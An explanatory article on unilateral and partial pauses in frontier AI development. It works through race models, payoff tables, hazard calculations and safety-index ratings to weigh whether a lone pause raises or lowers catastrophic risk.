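# Unilateral and partial AI pauses when competitors do not pause

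## What is a partial pause, and what is in a race model?

In a unilateral pause, one developer or state chooses to stop making its AI systems more capable while its rivals remain free to continue. An open letter made the idea of a pause widely known in 2023, and by the summer of 2026 people inside the industry were also calling for restraint. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. The signatories acknowledged that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. Race models are small mathematical games between developers, used to work out what happens if one of them slows down anyway.

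Suppose a leader, the actor with the most capable AI, has a six-month lead over one follower, meaning the follower is now where the leader was six months ago. The leader pauses for a year and the follower continues. By a simple calculation, the follower catches up after six months and pulls ahead for the rest of the year. Catching up may take longer, because some of a follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of capabilities from the leader through publication, imitation, theft or released models, and a paused leader leaves less and less to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), uses a catch-up time of 12 months. Both that figure and the six-month lead rest on judgements from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. On these inputs, the year's pause uses up the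 whole lead. The leader restarts with whatever extra safety research it did during the pause, level with a rival whose safety practices it never controlled.

### Kinds of pause

A partial pause binds some developers or states but not all, and a unilateral pause binds only one. A common rule limits development by every developer in the model, so whether a law is a common rule depends on which players the model includes. An American law that slows every American company is a common rule in a model of American companies, but a unilateral pause in a model whose two players are the United States and China.

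Pauses also differ in what the developer stops doing. A developer divides its compute (chips, and the data centres and electricity to run them) among serving customers, research to make AI more capable, and research to make it safer. The table shows the percentage of compute each use gets at full speed, as Gan (2026) assumes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, and under three kinds of restraint.

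| | Capability research | Safety research | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Halt to capability research | 0 | 55 | 45 |
| Halt to all research | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Slowdown by minimum shares | 5 | 25 | 70 |

A halt to all research is the simplest of these to enforce, since an inspector only has to check that no compute goes into training or improving models, but it also stops the safety work that might have justified the halt. A halt to capability research alone lets that work continue, but the AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell the two kinds of research apart, because most projects will mix them. Its proposal for a slowdown avoids this problem by setting minimum shares of compute for safety and requiring companies to publish what they do with that compute. Another way to slow down is to let companies use only older AI models, such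 as those at least nine months old, in their own research.

A delayed release is different because the developer keeps a finished model from the public while capability inside the company continues to rise. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that such hidden progress makes mutual restraint harder to sustain, because a longer lag before deployment lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

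### The parts of a race model

The actors in a race model are whoever makes the choices. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has three companies in its baseline, the paper on agreements has two countries, and Fudenberg and Koh's game has two firms.

Capability is a single number that measures how much an actor's best AI can do. Gan's scale covers the takeoff period, from 0, when AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses top human experts in every field. Fudenberg and Koh use a scale with no upper limit. In their model, each firm picks a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds.

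The lead can be measured as a capability gap, the distance between leader and follower on that scale, or as a raw lead, the number of months since the leader was where the follower is now. The same capability gap can correspond to very different raw leads. In Gan's calibration, a full-speed takeoff period lasts 18 months and the leader reaches the halfway point after about 15, so a gap of half the scale is a raw lead of about 15 months when the leader is at the halfway point and about 3 months when the leader reaches the end.

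Safety effort is time, compute or speed that an actor gives up to make its system less likely to cause a catastrophe. In Gan's models, this effort builds a stock of knowledge that protects later systems as well. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so a firm can be cautious only by slowing down.

The prize is what an actor gains by being ahead. It may go to whoever tends to arrive first, as in Gan's contest between companies, or accrue continuously, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. There, a firm's profit at each moment is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's, but because α is larger than β, both firms gain if they advance together and survive.

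The last part of a race model is the shared catastrophe, which ruins everyone no matter who causes it. It gives each actor a reason for restraint, but a weakened one. In Gan's model, a company that speeds up gets the full improvement in its odds of winning but counts only its own share of the loss from the danger it adds, which is one third when there are three companies.

### Best responses and the prisoner's dilemma

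An actor's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other actor does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every actor plays a best response, so none can gain by changing its choice alone. Gan's paper on agreements gives an example with two countries and illustrative numbers. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. They split control evenly if both pause or both advance, and a country that advances alone takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

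If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. If only one advances, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. If both advance, each gets 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The leader gets more by advancing than by pausing, whether the follower pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). The follower faces the same comparison, so the only equilibrium is for both to advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get by pausing together. A game with this ordering of payoffs is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios uses that term for the AI companies' position.

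A leader that pauses anyway moves from the bottom right cell to the top right. Its own payoff drops from 1.0 to 0.6, and the chance of catastrophe drops from 40 to 20 percent. In this example, a unilateral pause makes the world safer and leaves the pauser worse off. But the lower risk comes from assuming that one advancing country is less dangerous than two, and people who think a lone pause backfires dispute that assumption.

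The order of the payoffs is also open to dispute. If the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race were above roughly 53 percent, with the other numbers unchanged, racing against a rival that races would yield less than the 0.6 from staying paused. The game would then have two equilibria, each with one country pausing and the other going ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma view. It argues that racing raises catastrophic risks for the likely winner too, that winning may not bring the dominance advocates of racing expect, and that an actor can influence whether its opponent races. Fudenberg and Koh's formal results also cast doubt on that view when risk is high, because the racing equilibrium then disappears. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both possible. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint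 from a level start is not. Their equilibrium with restraint includes a kind of unilateral pause, in which the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and waits there while the follower races to catch up.

### Hazard, and how it adds up

Most of these models treat catastrophe as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over all the months gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

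P = 1 − exp(−H).

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe, P, of about 11 percent. P is below 12 percent because a catastrophe can happen in a given month only if none happened earlier. The difference between H and P is large at high values. In a worked example, the AI Futures Project supposes that P is 75 percent for a full-speed takeoff period, which corresponds to H = 1.39.

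Hazards from different developers add in the same way. If two developers each have a hazard of 1 percent a month, then H = 0.24 over a year, which gives a probability of about 21 percent. If one of them could reduce its own hazard to zero by pausing, the probability would fall to 11 percent. But if the pause also led the other developer to run a hazard above 2 percent a month, the probability would be higher than if neither had paused.

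A pausing developer cannot in fact bring its hazard to zero, because danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability, and it accrues with every month the system exists. Step hazard comes from training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accrues with each unit of capability gained. Gan writes the hazard at any moment as

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(−S),

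where F is capability, h(F) the state hazard at that level, k(F) the step hazard per unit of progress, and S the stock of safety knowledge. During a pause the speed is zero and the step term vanishes. The state term stays.

The pause only postpones the step hazard, unless the developer never restarts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next stretch of capability carries a total step hazard of 0.06 and that the state hazard is 0.5 percent a month throughout. A developer that crosses the stretch in a year accumulates 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12, an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. If it first pauses for a year and learns nothing, it adds another 0.06 and the chance rises to 16 percent. Safety research during the pause can make pausing safer than not pausing. In Gan's calibration, a year of research at the ordinary rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what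 it would have been. If that reduction applies to the crossing but not to the pause itself, the total chance of catastrophe is about 10 percent. The benefit of waiting comes entirely from what the developer learns during the pause, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard.

Other models treat step and state hazard differently. In Gan's model, step hazard is proportional to speed, so the total hazard over a given stretch of progress is the same at any pace. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), step hazard rises with a power of speed, and if that power exceeds one, covering the same stretch more slowly is safer. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only state hazard, which is present whenever the world's most capable system is above the safety threshold. A follower's pause then changes nothing while the follower remains behind,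 and a leader's pause reduces the danger only until the follower overtakes it.

### Models with a single decision-maker

Some of the best-known economic work on AI risk does not model a race. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models a society that chooses how long to run advanced AI. Over T years, consumption grows by a factor of exp(gT), where g is the annual growth rate, and the society survives with probability exp(−δT), where δ is the annual extinction hazard. It should continue until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. With 10 percent growth, a 1 percent hazard and logarithmic utility, a standard assumption about how people value consumption, the society runs AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a 2 percent hazard, it shuts AI down at once. Jones says the hazard figures are made up.

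Trammell and Aschenbrenner study a single path of technology, with at most one planner controlling it, and find much less support for delay. If risk depends on the level of technology, stopping keeps the hazard at its current level forever and makes catastrophe certain, whereas a world that moves quickly through the dangerous levels may survive. If risk comes only from transitions between levels, stopping completely is safest. In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

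These answers concern what everyone should do together. They cannot show what a partial pause does because they include no competitors who could overtake those who pause. In Jones's model, a single society ends the danger by shutting AI down. If there were two societies and only one shut AI down, the survival of both would depend on the other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) does model competition, and finds that risk depends on market structure and resource constraints as well as on technical matters.

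### How a partial pause can backfire or help

If the leading developer pauses and its competitors do not, a less careful developer may take the lead. The Nightly's *Anthropic urges AI pause, sees risk of losing control* reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, raised this danger in June 2026 while calling for a coordinated pause. Even if the leader stays ahead, its lead may shrink, leaving it less time to spend on safety before a competitor catches up. The delay may also let more actors reach dangerous capabilities, and each of them could cause a catastrophe.

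On the other hand, safety research done during the pause can protect every later model, including a rival's if the developer publishes it. A leader that pauses also gives its followers less to steal or distil (use as training material for their own models), which is why the AI Futures Project expects American restraint to slow China too. Rivals may slow down when the leader does, though in Gan's model of competing companies they do so only partially, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. The LessWrong essay *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* argues that a pause might also prompt governments to act, based on the reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model. After Mythos, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office called for a German AI safety institute, although that call was prompted by a new model and not a pause.

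## Does a pause hand the lead to a less careful developer?

A common objection to a unilateral pause is that somebody worse will take the pausing developer's place. This replacement argument has three premises:

1. Some developer will finish first, meaning that it will build AI that surpasses top human experts in every field, whether or not the leader pauses.
2. The leader is less likely to cause a catastrophe than the developer that would probably replace it.
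3. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of finishing first.

If all three are true, a pause has a downside, but the benefit may still outweigh it because the leader can use the pause to make its own system safer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, uses the argument to explain why Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone. If one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the more careful companies could no longer do useful safety work. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned when it first proposed such policies in 2023 that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went as fast as they could. Holden Karnofsky, who helped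 METR develop the proposal and later led the writing of Anthropic's current policy, repeats the warning in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He still thinks it is a mistake to get responsible developers to slow down when others will not.

Another version of the argument is about states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies building human-level AI before authoritarian states do. The concern here is what an authoritarian state would do with AI that works, which is a separate matter from how carefully it would build it.

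Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the risks of their field, disputed the argument in TIME in 2023. She compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because someone else might otherwise do so less carefully, but everyone falls in if the ice breaks. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, partly accepts the argument in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He agrees with it when the rival is sure to go ahead, but doubts that developers should assume this.

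### The break-even condition

Let q be the chance that the leader finishes first, and r the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. Otherwise a single rival finishes first, with a risk of R. The total chance of catastrophe is

qr + (1 − q)R.

A pause changes q to q′ and r to r′ and leaves R alone, so the total becomes q′r′ + (1 − q′)R. Subtracting the new total from the old one gives

qr − q′r′ − (q − q′)R.

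Since qr − q′r′ equals q(r − r′) + (q − q′)r′, the reduction in risk is

q(r − r′) − (q − q′)(R − r′).

The pause helps when q(r − r′) is greater than (q − q′)(R − r′). The left side is how much the leader's extra safety would reduce risk if the leader kept its original chance of finishing first. The right side is how much passing part of that chance to the rival increases risk.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause lowers the leader's chance of finishing first from 0.8 to 0.5 and its risk from 0.30 to 0.15. The left side is 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. The right side is 0.3 × (R − 0.15), which equals 0.12 when R is 0.55. The table shows the total chance of catastrophe, in percent, for three values of the rival's risk.

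| | R = 0.50 | R = 0.55 | R = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| Pause | 32.5 | 35 | 37.5 |

This pause does harm only if the rival is considerably riskier than the leader. At the break-even point, the rival's risk is almost twice the leader's risk without a pause. If the two were equally risky before the pause, any pause that made the leader safer would help, as long as the leader still had some chance of finishing first.

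The answer also depends on how much of its chance of winning the race the leader gives up. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer slows down without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race". Burning a lead keeps q roughly where it was, so any gain in safety is a net gain, but the developer has only as much time as its lead lasts. If the developer drops out, q′ is zero and the total risk is R, so dropping out helps only if the rival is safer than the leader would have been without pausing.

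Two simplifications in the formula favour the replacement argument. One is the assumption that the pause does nothing for the rival's safety. Carlsmith points out that a developer that has left the race can still publish safety research, and may have more resources for it. In the last column of the table, research that cut the rival's risk from 60 percent to below 57 percent would make the pause worthwhile. Advocates of racing reply that useful safety research requires the newest models, both to study and to help with the work. If so, a pausing developer could contribute less as its models aged.

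The other simplification is that only the first developer to finish can cause a catastrophe. Suppose instead that both eventually finish and that their failures are independent. With R = 0.6, the total risk is 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 72 percent, without a pause and 1 − 0.85 × 0.4, or 66 percent, with one. The order in which they finish no longer affects the total risk, so any safety the leader gains by pausing reduces it.

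### Will someone finish first anyway?

To show where the replacement argument holds, Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. One of them believes the chance of extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first and 60 percent if its competitor does. If the competitor is certain to rush, rushing too gives this country a lower risk of extinction and a world order it prefers if humanity survives.

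Even on these numbers, a pause could reduce total risk if the country stays in the race. Suppose the country would certainly finish first without a pause, and pausing lowers that chance to 70 percent. By the break-even formula, the pause reduces total risk if it brings the country's own risk from 50 percent to below about 46 percent. So a ten-point difference in safety, though a strong reason not to leave the race, is only a weak reason not to slow down.

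Carlsmith's main reply applies when the competitor might also hold back. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent if neither country rushes and 50 percent if one does. A country may then decide that a better position among the survivors isn't worth the added risk of rushing alone. Each country does best by copying the other, so there are two equilibria, one where both rush and one where both hold back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. A government that assumes its opponent will rush can cause the race it predicted. If a second country's rushing adds enough danger, holding back may even be the only equilibrium.

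He also describes a case worse than the prisoner's dilemma, in which a rival that does not believe in the risk may rush whatever others do and would not want even a mutual slowdown. The replacement argument is strongest against such a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible.

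Even a small chance that a pause leads all developers to stop can change whether it raises or lowers total risk. In the illustration with R = 0.6, the pause raises total risk from 36 to 37.5 percent. It would instead lower total risk if it had more than a 4 percent chance of leading all developers to halt, and that halt removed the danger. If a joint halt still left Carlsmith's 10 percent risk, the chance would have to exceed about 5.5 percent.

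Karnofsky doubts that a company pausing alone now would convince outsiders of the danger. A company can become unable to show that its models are safe long before it can persuade outsiders that they are dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of its models helping to produce weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused at this stage would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. He does not rule out that pausing alone as a warning could one day be the best option, depending on the evidence and politics at the time.

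### Costs and reasons outside the formula

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that restraint by democracies would let authoritarian countries take the lead, perhaps permanently. He thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. The formula can include this danger if R covers permanent authoritarian rule as well as accidents. In the illustration, raising R from 0.5 to 0.6 to account for it turns a helpful pause into a harmful one. A company deciding whether to pause therefore needs to know which rival would benefit, since the danger may be small if another company in the same country would take the lead.

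Delay also prolongs exposure to dangers that safe superintelligence might reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.1 percent a year for existential catastrophes of this kind, so a year's pause would add about 0.1 percentage points of risk, which is small compared with the differences in the table. He also considers the present generation's ordinary risk of death, about 0.75 percent a year. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence ended both risks, delay would be worth it as long as it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He expects the first few years of a delay to meet that threshold easily. But his calculation assumes an ideal slowdown that binds everyone, so it doesn't address the concern that a less careful developer would take the lead.

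Carlsmith's reasons for dropping out include two that do not depend on the total risk. A developer might refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if another developer would do it anyway, or it might follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. A lone pause also avoids his biggest worry about international restraint, that enforcing it could concentrate power over AI in very few hands.

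### How different are developers' safety practices?

The newest comparative ratings are in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks and published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. A panel of seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The overall score is an average on a scale from 0 to 4.3, where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The table also gives the grades in the three areas closest to catastrophic risk.

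| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

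The best and worst companies differ widely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for dangerous capabilities and use outside testers, while the reviewers found little or nothing to assess at several of the others. The top three differ much less from each other, and hardly at all in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. The index also reports the criticism that companies market their products as safer than the alternatives when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

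These grades do not translate directly into values of r and R, because nobody knows how much a better safety framework lowers the chance of catastrophe. The reviewers also worked mostly from public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that such evidence makes it hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. For instance, the institute could not assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft. The three Chinese companies in the table, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, have published no safety framework of their own. The institute gave reviewers an account of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge these companies by Western habits of disclosure alone.

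### Who would take over?

If the leading developer pauses, the next most capable developer takes the lead, and it may be fairly careful. If Anthropic paused and OpenAI or Google DeepMind went ahead, the new leader would be one of the two companies with safety ratings closest to Anthropic's. Anthropic, however, argues that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

With several rivals, the break-even condition still holds if R is the average of their risks, weighted by how much of the leader's lost chance each one gains. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that there are two rivals, one with a risk of 0.4 and a reckless one with a risk of 0.8. The pause then helps only if the reckless rival gains less than three eighths of the lost chance. If it gains a sixth, the average risk is about 0.47 and the pause helps, but if it gains half, the average is 0.6 and the pause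 does harm.

By this reasoning, if a pause binds more developers, the one that takes the lead may be less careful. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, the best-rated developer still free to continue would be Meta, at 1.32. If an American law stopped every American company, the remaining developers in the index would be the three Chinese companies and France's Mistral, none of which scored above 0.88. But a wider pause may also leave the remaining developers further behind the paused ones, and so less likely to overtake them. The ratings alone are therefore not enough to determine whether a national pause is riskier than a pause by one company.

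Developers' relative carefulness can also change quickly. Between the index's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A developer that pauses because its likely successor is careful is relying on that successor to still be careful when it finishes.

### Can a developer judge its own carefulness?

A developer that uses the replacement argument has to estimate both its own risk and its rival's, and it has a strong interest in the answer. Suppose the rival in the illustration is as careful as the leader, with a risk of 0.3, but the leader believes the figure is 0.6. The leader calculates that pausing would raise total risk from 36 to 37.5 percent, when pausing would actually lower it from 30 to 22.5 percent. If the rival makes the same mistake about the leader, each will think it has a duty to keep going.

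The computer scientist David Bau (2026), a self-described believer in Anthropic's approach, writes that the company's rationale of not leaving the work to someone less careful has always sounded odd to him, and even "convenient". Anthropic's first place in the index is some evidence that it is right to think itself more careful than other developers, but the index cannot show that the gap is big enough to justify continuing.

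Carlsmith publicly worked through a similar judgement before joining Anthropic in November 2025. He concluded that the company is probably good for the world, because the useful things it can do only as a leading developer seem to outweigh its contribution to the race. He was less sure than he would have liked. He also listed ways the job could distort his views, including the salary, the equity and being around people who think alike.

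The same pressure can affect a company's formal risk assessments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explain that under Anthropic's earlier policy, finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause. The company therefore had a reason not to find it. Karnofsky reports feeling this pressure inside the company. Basing decisions on a comparison with rivals creates a different temptation. If a company may proceed when it adds little to the total danger, it has a reason to conclude that it adds little. Williams and Freund support the new policy on balance and agree that the competitive problem is real, but they note that the policy required outside review of risk reports only in narrow circumstances and left Anthropic largely "grading its own homework".

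### Does a careful leader stay careful?

In the formula, r and R are the risks that developers will run when they finish, perhaps after years of further competition, so current practice is only a rough guide to them. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone near a danger threshold, some citing what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary safety system that has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. Stuart Russell, one of the index's reviewers, goes further, saying in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

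Karnofsky gives Anthropic as an example of how this happens. Its leadership thinks it reasonably likely that within two years its models will reach capabilities at which its old policy implied they should be protected against theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much. He opposes doing either while others continue. Anthropic, which has the best safety rating, may therefore go ahead with weaker security than it once thought necessary.

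Competition does not always reduce safety. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept its existing protections when it changed its policy. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective measures if the cost is comparable. If other developers made the same promise, one company's improvement could spread to the rest.

If a leader that does not pause becomes less careful under pressure, the case for pausing gets stronger. Suppose competition would raise the leader's risk from 0.30 to 0.45 without a pause, while a pause would still lower it to 0.15. If the rival's risk R is 0.6, the pause lowers total risk from 48 to 37.5 percent, and R would have to exceed 0.95 for the pause to raise total risk. But competition can also reduce the safety gained during the pause, because the leader restarts with its rival closer behind. If the leader's risk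 after the pause is 0.20 instead of 0.15, and the other numbers are as in the original illustration with R = 0.5, the pause raises total risk from 34 to 35 percent.

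## How does a smaller lead cut the safety a leader can afford?

After a pause, a leader may still be ahead but have less room for caution because its rival is closer. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a contest between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) first modeled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*.

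### The model

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Only the winner's safety level matters, because the winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

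The limit μ sets how much capability counts compared with recklessness. If μ is 0.1, teams differ by at most 0.1 in capability but can gain up to one point by dropping their precautions, so the most reckless team usually wins. If μ is 10, recklessness rarely changes how the teams rank.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

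Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. (This lead is a capability gap, so it has no unit of time.) If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. The follower therefore prefers to undercut the leader when

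s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

A leader with a lead of Δ can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

At full enmity, a team gets nothing from its rival's success. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can then choose a safety level of up to 0.3 without being overtaken. If it chose 0.4, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.1, and it would take that roughly 10 percent chance of success because it would otherwise get nothing. If the leader chooses 0.3, the follower cannot get ahead even by dropping every precaution, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken also falls to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80 percent.

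The table shows the risk of disaster, in percent, at other levels of enmity.

| Enmity | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lower enmity makes any given lead safer. But if the leader is short of complete safety, lower enmity also means that losing the same amount of lead adds more risk. Losing 0.1 adds 10 points of risk at full enmity and 20 points at half. A leader whose lead exceeds e can lose the excess without becoming less safe. At an enmity of 0.1, for example, a lead can shrink from 0.3 to 0.1 with no loss of safety.

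### Fear of losing and fear of disaster

Enmity measures how bad it is to lose to a rival relative to how bad a disaster would be, so a team that dreads disaster has low enmity even towards a bitter opponent. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) values the two outcomes separately. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival does, and −C in a catastrophe, where C can be far larger than the prize. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, enmity is then W/(1 + C). If the winner takes all (W = 1) and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (C = 9), enmity is 0.1, and even a lead of 0.1 supports complete safety.

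The follower's enmity limits how much safety the leader can choose, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader. Even a leader that is terrified of disaster cannot choose much safety without being undercut if its follower is more afraid of losing. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find something similar when states differ in how much they mind a disaster. They assume that autocracies mind less, and find that a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy.

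Roussel and colleagues also replace the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing, which is completely safe, and racing, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the two states are nearly level and do not fear catastrophe enough, both race. With a larger gap, there are some levels of fear at which the follower races but the leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway. If both fear catastrophe enough, both pause. In this model too, a leader that loses its lead can switch from pausing to racing.

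Fear of disaster restrains a follower only if overtaking the leader would make disaster more likely. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes a race already under way in which a catastrophe harms both sides equally, whoever causes it. That harm then cancels out of each side's decision about when to deploy, so the prospect of a worse catastrophe doesn't slow either side down. The assumption fits a careful leader and a careless follower much less well than it fits rivals who think the danger is the same whoever wins.

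### What teams know, and how many there are

The rule that safety equals lead divided by enmity applies only when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses the same safety level, μ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses c/(en − e + 1). Safety is capped at 1 in both cases. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster, in percent, when capabilities range from 0 to 1.

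| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 83 | 83 |

The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Losing a lead then does no harm, because nobody knows the lead exists. If each team knows only its own capability, a leader that loses ground still cuts its safety, but by less than it would if all capabilities were public. With two teams at full enmity, it cuts safety by 0.05 for every 0.1 of capability it loses, half as much as with public information.

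Secrecy between rivals can be safer or riskier than openness. With two teams at half enmity, openness is safer. With full enmity and capabilities that range up to 2, the risk is 33 percent under secrecy and 42 percent under openness. When capabilities are secret, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the winner is reckless whenever the second team is close, which happens more often.

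Adding teams to a race usually raises the risk. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, which tends to shrink as more teams join. With n teams and capabilities ranging from 0 to μ, the average lead is μ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five cuts it from a third of the range to a sixth. A newcomer far behind the second team doesn't change the leader's safety. Adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. With capabilities from 0 to 4 and enmity of one half, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

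### Spending a lead and losing it

*Racing to the Precipice* models the race as a single choice by each team, so no team can stop for six months, learn something and start again. A pause can enter the model only as a smaller lead, and a smaller lead never makes the leader safer. The model gives this result because it leaves out whatever the leader does during the pause.

The model does, however, include a different kind of slowdown, in which a leader gives up some or all of its lead to be more careful. A leader with a lead of 0.3 and a safety level of 0.3 gives up its whole advantage and finishes level with a follower that took no precautions. A company that stops all research and only serves its customers for six months loses the same ground but gains little safety. Most real pauses would combine the two, so judging one requires estimating how much lead it uses up and how much safety it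 adds.

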